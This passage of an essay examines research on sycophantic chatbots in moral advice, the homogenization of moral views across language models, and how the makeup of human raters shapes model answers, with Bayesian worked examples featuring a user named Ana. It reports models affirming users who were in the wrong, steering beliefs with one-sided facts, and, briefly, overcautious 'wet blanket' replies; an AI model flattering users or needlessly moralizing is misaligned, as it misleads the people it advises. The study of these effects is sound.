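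People's messages also changed, with 75 percent of those who read disapproving replies apologizing or admitting fault, compared with 50 percent of those who read affirming ones. Neither the reply's tone nor its supposed source made a significant difference to either rating, although participants trusted the reply more when they thought a person had written it. Landes and colleagues also found that people's trust in an adviser hardly affected how far its advice moved them. The affirming replies may have had their effect partly because they mentioned the other person's perspective less often.

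Participants also preferred the affirming replies. They rated them 9 to 15 percent higher in quality, trusted the affirming model 6 to 9 percent more, and were 13 percent more willing to use it again. Many described the affirming models as "objective" or "fair". If companies train models on ratings like these, training will favor the kind of replies that made people less willing to apologize.

However, none of the experiments had a neutral group, so part of each difference may come from disapproval making people doubt themselves. Cheng and colleagues explain that they left this group out because participants often read neutral replies as affirming. In the third experiment, nobody had judged the participants' own conflicts, so some participants may have been in the right, and the disapproving chatbot would have misled them. The experiment shows that a chatbot's attitude changes how people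 judge their own conduct, but not that affirmation made their judgments less accurate.

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect on political opinions. Its three experiments covered 3,285 people, four topics and four models. Short conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while a chatbot that challenged them had the opposite effect. People saw the sycophantic chatbot as unbiased and the challenging one as highly biased. They enjoyed the sycophantic conversations because the chatbot validated them, but their attitudes changed because it presented a one-sided selection of facts.

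Facts can mislead in this way even when they are all true and the listener reasons perfectly. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, imagine someone who revises her beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. She tells a chatbot her current hypothesis, and the chatbot gives her an example chosen to fit it. She assumes that the example is a fair sample of the world, so her confidence rises. But the chatbot would have supplied a fitting example for any hypothesis. Averaging over the hypotheses she might have stated and the examples she might have received, Batista and Griffiths prove that

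average of *p*(*h* | *d*₀, *d*₁) = *p*(*h* | *d*₀),

where *p*(*h* | …) is the probability she gives to a hypothesis *h*, *d*₀ is the evidence she had before the conversation and *d*₁ is the chatbot's example. A large group of such people would get no closer to the truth, while each of them became surer of whatever she had first suggested.

In one experiment, 557 people tried to discover a rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but a natural first guess is that they go up by two. A chatbot that follows this guess might offer 8, 10, 12, which fits both rules and seems to confirm the narrower one. Among people who saw random sets of even numbers, 29.5 percent found the rule, and the group's confidence fell by 57 points on a 100-point scale. Among those who used GPT-5.1 without special instructions, only 5.9 percent found it, yet the group's confidence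 rose by 5 points.

The puzzle has low stakes and a definite answer. Batista and Griffiths leave open how the effect would differ for deeply held beliefs. It could be weaker, because such beliefs are harder to shift, or stronger, because developers train models to avoid giving offence on such subjects. But moral advice allows the same kind of selection. If Ana suggests that her good intentions excuse her, a chatbot can easily give true and relevant examples of people whose good intentions excused them.

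People may also learn to allow for flattery. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave sycophantic AI advice to 1,500 participants across 30 decision problems, and the advice brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together. They suggest that people discounted the AI's general tendency to agree but still responded to differences in the advice. Lukewarm approval from a flatterer, for instance, is a bad sign. Rathje and colleagues instructed their chatbots to validate users, so the replies may have offered fewer such clues. Conlon and Schwardmann also studied economic choices, and people may find it harder to discount praise of their own character.

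### How much an affirmation is worth

The right amount of discounting depends on how often a model affirms users who are in the right and how often it affirms those who are in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues' Reddit result gives 51 percent for the second rate. For the first, let us assume 85 percent. If Ana thinks it equally likely that she was in the right and in the wrong, and the chatbot affirms her, then

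probability that she was in the right = (0.5 × 0.85) / (0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.51) ≈ 0.63.

The affirmation is some evidence, but it should raise her confidence only from 50 percent to about 63. If she instead believes the chatbot affirms just 10 percent of users who did wrong, rather than 51 percent, her confidence rises to about 89 percent. More than 25 points of that confidence then come from her mistaken belief about the chatbot, not from anything she has learned about the divorce or her friend.

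On the same figures, criticism is more informative than affirmation. If every reply either affirms or criticizes, the model criticizes 49 percent of users who did wrong and only 15 percent of those who didn't. A critical reply should therefore lower Ana's confidence that she did nothing wrong from 50 percent to about 23 percent. Affirmation from a less sycophantic model would also be more informative. If a newer model affirmed only half as many users who did wrong, its affirmation should raise her confidence from 50 percent to about 77 percent.

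### Debunking a belief and debunking confidence

Sycophancy is at least partly off-track, since many models tell whichever side describes a conflict to them that it did nothing wrong. But the size test gives a different result here than it would for an adviser whose verdict depends on the order of the options. Suppose Ana had thought carefully about the quarrel before she consulted the chatbot, and was already 80 percent sure that she had done nothing wrong. The chatbot's agreement should raise her confidence to about 87 percent, but if she underestimates its sycophancy as before, her confidence will rise to 97 percent. When she discovers her mistake, she should lower her confidence by 10 points but keep the belief, because sycophancy was not its main basis.

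This may be the usual case when people ask about their own conduct. Judging from the percentages that Cheng and colleagues report, in the imagined conflicts, people who read disapproval rated themselves at about 3.3 to 3.6 on being in the right, below the midpoint of 4, while those who read affirmation rated themselves above 5. But people who discussed their own conflicts averaged about 4.2 after disapproval and 5.2 after affirmation, so both groups leaned toward being in the right. The chatbot's attitude probably affected how sure many of them were rather than which side they took, though some may have switched sides without it showing in the averages.

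A partial loss of confidence can change what a person ought to do. An apology takes little effort, so Ana might decide to apologize unless she is at least 90 percent sure that she did nothing wrong. If the debunking argument lowered her confidence from 97 to 87 percent, she would still believe that she did nothing wrong, but she would no longer be sure enough to decide against apologizing.

If Ana was undecided, or thought she had probably done wrong, until the chatbot reassured her, the belief itself is based mainly on sycophancy. A belief she brings to the chatbot may also have come from an earlier chatbot conversation. If the chatbot persuaded her with a one-sided selection of facts, as in Rathje and colleagues' experiments, she needs to find out what it left out as well as lower her confidence.

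### Whether Reddit is right and support is wrong

The 51 percent figure depends on the assumption that the forum was right to blame the posters. Its voters have no special moral authority, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the verdicts may reflect a particular population's norms. They report similar results with other judges, such as paid online workers, but those judges could share the voters' mistakes.

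The result changes little if the forum is sometimes wrong. Suppose it wrongly blamed one poster in five, and the models affirmed 85 percent of these innocent posters, as they would other users in the right. To reach 51 percent overall, they must have affirmed 42.5 percent of the posters who had done wrong. An affirmation should then raise Ana's confidence from 50 percent to about 67 instead of 63, still far below 89. Some of the other evidence relies less on the forum. The models affirmed a set of harmful acts 47 percent of the time. One of these acts was adding a former supervisor's signature to a document, which hardly anyone would defend.

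Klem and Peters's paired posts, which tell the same conflict from each side, come closest to avoiding the problem, because a model that clears both narrators has usually contradicted itself, whoever was at fault. The test can mislead if both people are blameless or if the second version emphasizes facts that make its narrator look better. Still, a user who has told only her own side can't know whether the chatbot would have cleared her friend just as readily if the friend had told the story.

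The other objection is that supportive advice is often good. People who ask whether they wronged someone may be blaming themselves too much, and a model can acknowledge that a friend's silence hurts without taking sides. Models can also err in the opposite direction. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gave slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralizing. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) reports excessive criticism alongside sycophancy because reducing one can increase the other.

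Supportive advice may be kind and even correct without being good evidence, but a harsher chatbot's affirmations are not necessarily more informative. A model that affirmed 50 percent of users in the right and 30 percent of those in the wrong would affirm far fewer people than one with rates of 85 and 51 percent. But the ratio between the two rates would be the same, so its affirmation would still raise Ana's confidence that she was in the right from 50 percent to only about 63 percent.

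## Homogenization of moral views

Homogenization makes people's moral views more alike, whereas a sycophantic chatbot can have the opposite effect by leaving both people in a quarrel more certain that they are right. A single model may give all its users much the same answer to a moral question, and models from different developers may give the same answer too. There is much less evidence about whether users' own views become more alike as a result.

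### How much one model repeats itself

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) measured how much language models repeat themselves. The researchers gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. Another program turned every answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar content got similar lists. The researchers compared these lists to score similarity. Identical answers score 1, and answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. In 79 percent of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8.

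This is less striking than it sounds, because answers to the same request share a topic and a format. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that this makes answers similar even if one compares time to a river and another to a thief. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, they found that 20 to 32 percent still scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs did so two to three times as often, so shared topic and format don't explain all of the similarity. But people also compare time to a river, and neither study included human answers for comparison.

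The closest evidence on moral views, as opposed to metaphors, comes from *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*. Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) took 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 reader judgments from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. They asked ten models about each dilemma as many times as readers had judged it, then compared the share of verdicts that called the behaviour acceptable. For the best single models, this share differed from the readers' share by 25 percentage points on average. The models came close when readers nearly all agreed, but when readers were split almost evenly, the GPT models differed from them by about 34 points, because even the best models often settled on one verdict, usually "acceptable".

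The models' reasons also varied less than the readers'. The models' ten most common values made up 81.6 percent of the values in their explanations, compared with 35.2 percent for the readers' ten most common. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3 percent of the models' values and 5.5 percent of the readers'. This suggests that people would hear a narrower range of reasons if a few models replaced many advisers. It doesn't show that a model has a narrower outlook than a person, because the comparison is between ten models and a large crowd, and a single reader who answered the same question 30 times would also repeat herself.

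Preference training could produce this pattern, since it favours the majority's answer. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar result for dilemmas about self-driving cars. The larger models' preferences match the human average, but they are almost all-or-nothing, while people's are a matter of degree.

### Whether different models agree

A user who distrusts one model's verdict can ask another, but this helps little if both tend to make the same mistakes. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) tested agreement without similarity scores by asking 105 models for single words in 96 categories, eight times each. Asked to name a tree, the models said "oak" 95 percent of the time. Their answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories that allowed a comparison. But "Name a virtue" was among the least concentrated categories. The most common answer,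 honesty, made up only 23 percent of responses, so models that agree on other subjects may not agree about morality.

Different language models seem to use the same arguments. In *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) compared essays by five models with 1,039 essays people had written for 195 *New York Times* debates. Within a debate, 65.3 percent of the human writers' main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4 percent of the models'. In the debate on whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models recommended keeping up basic hygiene but giving up the pursuit of total sterility, while only two of the nine human writers did. The newspaper had invited its writers, presumably in part because they disagreed, so a random group of people might have repeated one another more.

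*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) compared the verdicts and reasons that language models and people gave on 500 moral questions. Any two of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 gave the same verdict 91.2 percent of the time on average, compared with 88.1 percent for two people. The gap was much larger for reasons. When models or people judged an everyday act wrong, they chose the principles it violated from a list of ten, such as avoiding harm and keeping promises. The study measured the overlap between two sets of choices by dividing the number of principles in both sets by the number in either. This overlap averaged 0.69 for the models and 0.42 for the people, but only five people took part.

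Older evidence points against homogenization. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas*, had seven models judge 10,826 conflicts from the same Reddit forum. Each model was fairly consistent with itself, but the models often disagreed. In one post, the poster had refused to go into a shop to buy emergency contraception for a sister with social anxiety. Two models blamed the poster, two blamed the sister, two blamed nobody and one blamed both. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* gives the agreement between models as −0.64 to 0.34, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

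These seven models included GPT-3.5 and several small ones, so leading models may have become more alike since then. There was some sign of this by May 2023, when *Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios* reported that most models were uncertain about ambiguous questions, such as whether to tell a white lie, but that a few large commercial models shared clear preferences. But the questions also differed, since Machidon and colleagues chose short, clear ones, usually with two possible answers, while Sachdeva and van Nuenen used messy conflicts with five possible verdicts. Testing current models on those conflicts would help show which difference matters.

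### Whether people's views converge

The best evidence about people's own views comes from experiments with writing assistants, which suggest text as someone types. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant set up to argue for one side, which changed both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

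*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* describes two later experiments with 2,582 people, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University. The issues included the death penalty, voting rights for felons and standardized testing, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. People who saw AI autocomplete suggestions favouring one side moved toward that side by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, as PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* reports. Most didn't notice the influence.

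Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not prevent the shift. A debunking argument is also a kind of warning, so people may accept one and still keep the opinion it undermines. According to Digital Watch, the researchers attribute the shift to users writing the biased views themselves, which can change what they think. But PsyPost reports that opinions also shifted among the roughly 30 percent of participants who accepted none of the suggestions, so this can't be the whole explanation.

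The death penalty is both a moral and a political issue, while standardized testing is mostly a policy question. Neither experiment involved people judging their own conduct or a particular act. Lyu and colleagues' experiment, in which chatbots moved people toward a moral theory, is more relevant to moral belief. It suggests that if everyone talked to the same one of those chatbots, their views would tend to move in the same direction.

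People can all move in the same direction without converging, though. If everyone moves half a point toward opposing the death penalty, they disagree with one another as much as before. Opinions become more alike only if people far from the model's position move further toward it than people close to it. For example, if each person moved 15 percent of the way to the model's position, the spread of opinion would shrink by 15 percent. We cannot tell from an average shift alone whether opinions converged.

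Other experiments measured only what people wrote. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) studied 118 people in India and the United States and found that AI suggestions led the Indian participants to write in a more Western style. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness. Essays by people who relied heavily on a model were nearly 70 percent more likely to be neutral. But participants chose how much to rely on the model, and those without a firm opinion may have relied on it more.

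The 2025 review *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* argues that models make people's language, perspectives and reasoning more alike. The experiments on writing assistants make it plausible that this would happen to moral views too. To test this prediction, researchers would have to track how varied a population's moral opinions are over time.

### What other people's agreement is worth

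People usually treat agreement as evidence, and they are right to when those who agree have judged independently. Suppose Ana asks five friends whether she did wrong by mentioning the divorce. She assumes that they judge independently and that each is right about such questions 70 percent of the time. If she starts at 50 percent and all five say she did nothing wrong, her confidence that they are right should rise to about 99 percent (0.7⁵ divided by 0.7⁵ + 0.3⁵). Then she learns that all five asked the same chatbot and repeated its answer. If the chatbot is also right 70 percent of the time, the five opinions provide only as much evidence as one, and her confidence should fall to 70 percent.

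Most cases lie between complete independence and complete copying. Statisticians describe them with the effective sample size, which is the number of independent judges whose average opinion would be equally accurate. Suppose that *n* people's errors have the same variance *σ*², and that the correlation between any two people's errors is *ρ*. The error of their average then has a variance of *σ*²(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) / *n*. For *m* independent judges it would be *σ*² / *m*. Setting the two equal gives

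effective sample size = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

With 1,000 people and a *ρ* of 0.1, the effective sample size is about ten. Asking another 9,000 people would hardly increase it, because it can never exceed 1/*ρ*.

Modest deference is enough to produce a correlation of 0.1. Suppose that each person adopts the same model's verdict with probability *q* and otherwise judges independently, and that the model is wrong as often as people are. Two people then share an error through the model only if both adopt its verdict, so *ρ* = *q*², and a *q* of 0.32 is enough. For comparison, in an experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judging whether groups of faces looked more sad or more happy changed their answer on about 33 percent of the trials in which an AI disagreed with them. The correlation would be lower if people were more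 stubborn about morality than about faces, or if they used several models that make different mistakes.

Copying a model can make each person more accurate but the majority less accurate. Suppose each person judging alone is right 60 percent of the time and a model is right 90 percent of the time. A majority of 1,000 people judging independently would almost certainly be right, but if they all copy the model, the majority will be wrong 10 percent of the time.

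The problem can compound if models also learn from their users. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) describes a loop in which users treat a model's answer as independent evidence, although its developers trained it partly on users' opinions. The users therefore count their own opinions twice. In the paper's mathematical version, a group of people and one AI keep estimating an unknown quantity. The AI gives each person's opinion a weight of *λ*₁, and each person gives the AI's opinion a weight of *λ*₂. If the number of people times *λ*₁ times *λ*₂ is greater than 1, the group never settles on the true value, however much evidence its members collect. With 100 people, this happens if both weights are above 0.1.

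Real users can check facts and talk to one another, which might break the loop. In records of real conversations with GPT models, Qiu and colleagues found that the variety of concepts in users' messages dropped after new versions came out, but in some cases rose over time. Either change could reflect a shift in what people used the models for rather than in what they believed.

### Lost independence and hidden disagreement

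People may converge on the truth, so convergence does not make a process off-track. Everyone who asks a model whether slavery was wrong should get the same answer. We have to apply the irrelevance and insensitivity tests to a model's answers to find out whether they are off-track, and the number of people who receive the answers does not affect the result.

Ana's case illustrates how lost independence differs from an off-track process. When she learned that her friends had all asked the same chatbot, her confidence fell from 99 to 70 percent and no further, because the chatbot's answer was still some evidence. If the chatbot cleared everybody, its answer would be no evidence, and her confidence should return to 50 percent even if only one friend had consulted it. Lost independence removes the support that a belief gets from other people's agreement, but not the support from their shared source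 or from reasons the believer has weighed for herself.

The result of the size test therefore depends on how much a belief rests on other people's agreement. Someone who condemns torture because of what it does to the victim loses little support for her view if she learns that her neighbours got theirs from a chatbot. But if she thinks it is fine to read her partner's messages mainly because everyone she knows thinks so, learning that they got that opinion from a chatbot may remove most of her support for it.

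Agreement among people who share a source can still be evidence if they check what they are told. Suppose each of Ana's five friends independently has a 20 percent chance of rejecting a wrong verdict and would always accept a right one. The chance that all five accept a wrong verdict is then about 33 percent, so their agreement should leave her about 88 percent confident, compared with 70 percent if they had checked nothing. How much people check is uncertain, since Landes and colleagues' participants rejected absurd advice but often followed advice given without reasons.

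Homogenization makes moral mistakes harder to correct. People often discover such mistakes because somebody objects, and a model's developers are less likely to hear objections if its users have all come to share its opinion. The ratings used in training may not help developers find these mistakes either. Kim and colleagues found that automated evaluators built to reflect human preferences favoured common arguments over rare ones, and essays written by models over essays written by people.

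Similar answers can also hide existing disagreement. In Russo and colleagues' most contested dilemmas, a user who asked once would usually have received the same verdict as everyone else, and the verdict itself would not have shown that nearly half of the forum's readers disagreed. If people who know the same facts are evenly divided, that is normally a reason to be less sure. A user who doesn't know about the division may be too confident even if the verdict is correct.

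### Schools, religions and newspapers

Schools, religions and newspapers also make people's moral views more alike, and few would conclude that people should distrust everything they learned at school. People's moral errors were never independent, but the effect of making them more correlated depends on how correlated they already were. If the correlation is 0.3, 1,000 people are equivalent to about 3.3 independent judges, and raising it to 0.4 reduces this only to 2.5. Raising it from 0.01 to 0.11 reduces the number from 91 to 9. Models may therefore do the most damage on questions that people used to judge fairly independently. Whether Ana should have mentioned her friend's divorce may be such a question, since many religions have a teaching on divorce but probably none covers this.

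The comparison also shows that agreement among people with the same upbringing already deserved less weight than agreement among people who formed their views independently. People can allow for this if they know where others learned their opinions, as they usually do with members of the same church. But a friend who repeats a chatbot's verdict may not mention the chatbot, and someone whose opinion came from a writing assistant may not know that it did. Religions also disagree with one another, so a believer with doubts can find other views by looking at another religion. Consulting another model helps in the same way only if models' moral verdicts differ, and the evidence on how much they differ is mixed.

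On the other hand, a model can show people views that nobody around them holds. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) tested 21 models on everyday requests, like help with writing, and found that the models could express traditional values, such as religious belief, but seldom did so by default. When the models generated four answers to a request separately, at least one answer expressed traditional values for only 15 percent of requests. When the researchers asked a model for four answers that "represent diverse values", this rose to 60 percent.

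Language models leave out some arguments even when asked for variety. When Kim and colleagues asked models for essays that differed as much as possible, a typical model produced about half of the main arguments that human writers had made, and added some that none of them had raised. The five models together covered 98 percent of the arguments that several writers had made, but only 68 percent of those that a single writer had made. Users are probably least likely to hear these rarer arguments elsewhere.

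Most users probably don't ask for variety, although developers could instruct a model to provide it. If Ana asked for four different views of her quarrel, she might find a consideration she had missed and could weigh it for herself. But she still wouldn't know how many people would hold each view after thinking about it, because all four would come from the same model.

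## The demographics of the people who rate model answers

When a model gives nearly all its users the same answer to a disputed moral question, that answer may depend on who its developers recruited to rate its answers. Suppose Ana asks a chatbot whether it would be wrong to move her mother into a care home against her mother's wishes. The chatbot answers that the move would be acceptable, and Ana believes it. Then she learns that most of its raters were under 35, and that ratings from older people would probably have led it to give the opposite answer.

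### How the mix of raters can decide an answer

Suppose, with invented figures, that 60 percent of group A prefer answer 1, which approves of the move, but only 20 percent of group B do. If group A makes up 80 percent of the raters, then

share of raters who prefer answer 1 = 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.52.

In an evenly divided pool, the share of raters who prefer Answer 1 is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.40. Answer 1 wins in the first pool and loses in the second, although each group's preferences are the same in both. It loses whenever group A makes up less than 75 percent of the pool.

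A standard reward model learns from these choices without information about who made them. Under the formula that links scores to choices, answer 1 scores 0.08 points higher than the other answer with the first pool and 0.41 points lower with the even one. Training a language model on these scores can then enlarge the difference between the pools, as it can enlarge the effect of raters' taste for flattery. If the language model starts out giving the two answers equally often, and training pushes toward high scores with a *β* of 5, it will then give answer 1 about 60 percent of the time with the first pool and 12 percent with the even one.

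### Who the raters are

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the people who rated answers for OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI, and 19 of them answered a voluntary survey. Of the respondents, 22 percent were Filipino, 22 percent Bangladeshi and 17 percent American. About three quarters were under 35, and nobody was 65 or over. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) had described an earlier group of OpenAI's raters as more likely to be White and American.

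These figures are weaker evidence of the raters' influence than they seem. Ouyang and colleagues chose contractors partly by how often they agreed with the researchers when flagging sensitive text and ranking answers, with a rough cutoff of 75 percent. The researchers also wrote the instructions and answered the contractors' questions in a shared chat room. They acknowledge that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as well as the contractors'. A Filipino contractor's choices may therefore have reflected OpenAI's wishes more than opinions common in the Philippines.

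Academic researchers have tried to recruit more widely. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) paid 1,500 people from 75 countries £9 an hour to talk with 21 models and rate the answers. They encouraged participants to raise controversial subjects, gave them no guidelines on what makes an answer good, and linked every rating to a profile of the rater. Participants mostly agreed that answers should be factual, fluent and helpful, and rated the importance of these qualities at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average. They were much more divided about the importance of value alignment, which they rated at 54 on average. But the participants all spoke English and were still disproportionately White, Western and educated.

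Human raters may also have less influence than they once did. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, still calls human feedback the dominant method, but describes feedback from language models as a major new trend. Model feedback is much cheaper, and in early studies it worked about as well as human feedback or better on benchmarks. In Constitutional AI, a form of model feedback based on written principles, the developers choose the principles, though in one variation they are chosen by an outside group selected to be representative.

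Written principles do not remove the influence of background, because someone still has to choose them and the judging model's training affects how it applies them. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that quirks in the judging model's answers can affect its judgments and pass to the model it helps train.

Coyne also finds that technical reports often give only partial reasons, or none, for how developers chose and instructed their raters. To know whether raters' backgrounds explain a current chatbot's advice, Ana would need to find out how much of the feedback came from people, who those people were, and what the developer told them to prefer.

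### Separating raters from training text and company policy

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) compared nine models' answers to 1,498 questions from American opinion polls with those of 60 demographic groups. They scored each match by how far the model's answers would have to move along the answer scale to coincide with the group's, with 1 for a perfect match. OpenAI's davinci, trained only on text, matched conservatives (0.773) and liberals (0.774) about equally well. The later text-davinci-003, tuned with human feedback, matched liberals (0.721) better than conservatives (0.683). More generally, feedback-tuned models best matched groups that were more liberal, educated and wealthy.

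text-davinci-003 was actually further from both groups than davinci was, but it lost more ground with conservatives. It tended to express one dominant view where people are divided. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99 percent.

Santurkar and colleagues did not show that the raters caused the differences between the models. The models may also have differed in their training text and in the instructions developers gave to raters. If OpenAI's contractors for text-davinci-003 resembled those in the 2022 survey, few were American, so the model's answers can't simply reflect the views of American liberals among them. All nine models also represented Americans aged 65 and over poorly. Some of these models were trained only on text, without human ratings, so a shortage of older raters can't be the whole explanation.

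Researchers can separate the causes by keeping the ratings the same and changing the model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that one developer trained on the same human choices, one starting from Google's Gemma and the other from Meta's Llama. When they scored one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Gemma version scored variations of "Love" highest and the Llama version scored variations of "Freedom" highest. Across ten public reward models and many similar, positively worded questions, those built on Llama ranked words about fairness and authority higher, while those built on Gemma ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher.

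Christian and colleagues found a similar split between love and freedom in versions of Gemma and Llama trained only on text. When they trained their own reward models, the gap narrowed as they added human choices, and about 100,000 choices largely closed it. But a third model, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000. The same raters can therefore produce different moral emphases in different models, although a preference for single words doesn't show how a model would respond about Ana's mother.

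The reverse experiment keeps the model the same and changes the raters. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who judged answers to prompts about gender. They then trained seven models separately on different groups' ratings. Training on women's ratings made answers about 3.5 percentage points less toxic than training on men's. Answers were about 5 points more emotionally aware after training on liberals' ratings than on conservatives', and after training on White participants' ratings than on Black participants'.

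How the researchers combined the ratings mattered more than whose ratings they used. Training on every rating reduced toxicity by about 8 points more than training on the majority vote for each answer. A majority vote discards the objections of even a large minority. But toxicity and emotional awareness partly concern tone, so these figures don't show how often a different group of raters would reverse a moral verdict.

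A further result suggests that replacing one group of raters with another would often change little. Ouyang and colleagues split their contractors into five groups and trained reward models on the choices of four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of contractors in those four groups 72.4 percent of the time, and the choices of the fifth group 69.6 percent of the time. However, all the contractors came from the same two companies, and most of the tasks were ordinary writing requests.

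In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 raters chose the better of two actions in a range of situations. Different demographic groups chose actions showing a given trait about equally often, but they could have chosen those actions in different situations.

Even so, a decision about which raters to count can change many results. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, removed the most inconsistent raters from human feedback data, the majority's verdict on harm reversed for 18.6 percent of prompts. They selected raters by consistency, not background, but a developer who did the same could unintentionally change the demographic mix.

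### Contingency and error

Philosophers have long worried about beliefs that depend on a person's background. Vavova's *Irrelevant Influences* (2016) begins with the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. Cohen later noticed that Oxford graduates of his generation tended to accept a sharp distinction between statements true because of what words mean, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", and statements true because of how the world is. Harvard graduates knew the same arguments but tended to reject the distinction. Cohen accepted it, and he was disturbed to think he did so because he had gone to Oxford.

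Vavova calls an influence irrelevant if it affected someone's belief but has no bearing on whether the belief is true. Like Demaree-Cotton, she thinks such influences are too common for all of them to undermine beliefs. But she also rejects the view she attributes to Ronald Dworkin, that a person with good arguments can just count herself lucky to have had the right upbringing. Someone who learns that a hypnotist made her believe that Portland is the capital of Maine should doubt that belief, even though what she learned is about herself, not Maine.

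According to Vavova, discovering an influence on a belief gives someone reason to doubt it if the discovery makes error probable, but not if it only reminds them that error is possible. She imagines an experiment in which people find some data on pet therapy convincing. They then learn that hidden cues in a video had primed half of them to misread the data. Each participant now has about a 50 percent chance of being in that half, and should become less confident. The experimenter might have been primed too, but she has no evidence of it and can keep her beliefs.

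Vavova concludes that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. An independent reason doesn't rely on the disputed belief or on the arguments for it. She rejects the stricter rule that people must revise a belief unless they have independent reason to think they are *not* mistaken. That rule leads to general scepticism, because people can't set aside all their beliefs and still have grounds for trusting themselves.

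Cohen has reason to worry by this standard. He considered Oxford and Harvard equally good, so if the question has a right answer, he had no independent reason to think the mistake was Harvard's. If he had learned that Harvard's professors were much more charismatic, and their students more likely to follow them uncritically, he could have kept his belief.

The thought "I would believe otherwise had the raters been different" shows only that the belief depended on who the raters were. Suppose Ana's chatbot is right about questions like hers 70 percent of the time. Learning that the developer could have hired other people should leave her confidence at 70 percent. Her confidence should fall to 50 percent if she learns that an equally reliable pool of raters, whose errors are independent, would have produced the opposite verdict, and rise to about 84 percent (0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09)) if she learns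 that it would have produced the same one.

The other pool of raters doesn't have to exist for this to work. Vavova discusses a version of Cohen's case in which Harvard has no graduate students, but Cohen has good reason to believe that they would have disagreed with him, and his worry remains. Ana likewise needs only good evidence of what the other raters would have favoured and an independent reason to think they would have been at least as reliable.

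Some alternative pools of raters clearly fail this condition. Slaveholders would have trained a model to defend slavery, but that is no reason to doubt that slavery was wrong. They had a financial interest in defending it, and a person can see this without relying on her own opinion of slavery.

### Whether other raters would know better

Ana may have reason to doubt her chatbot because people become raters by accepting a particular wage, reading English and living where a contractor recruits, none of which has an obvious connection with moral insight. Developers may therefore have no reason to think their raters are better judges than the people they didn't hire. If those people would have favoured the opposite answer, Ana is in much the same position as Cohen.

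But choosing people by something unrelated to insight, as courts deliberately do when they draw jurors by lot, is a problem only on questions where equally good pools would disagree, and for most questions Ana has no evidence that they would. Some developers also try to select for judgment. Ouyang and colleagues looked for contractors who were sensitive to different groups' preferences and good at recognizing harmful answers, although they measured this partly by how often the contractors agreed with them.

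A better argument for doubt is that the selection of raters leaves out people who know something relevant. Coyne appeals to standpoint epistemology, the view that people's social position can help them notice what others miss. Someone who lives in a care home may know how it feels to lose control over when she eats and who enters her room. If the raters included few such people, they may have given these losses too little weight. *Nothing Comes Without Its World* also draws on feminist epistemology to criticize how human feedback represents people. González Barman, Lohse and de Regt (2024; published in *Philosophy and Technology* in 2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a range of perspectives would have epistemic as well as ethical advantages.

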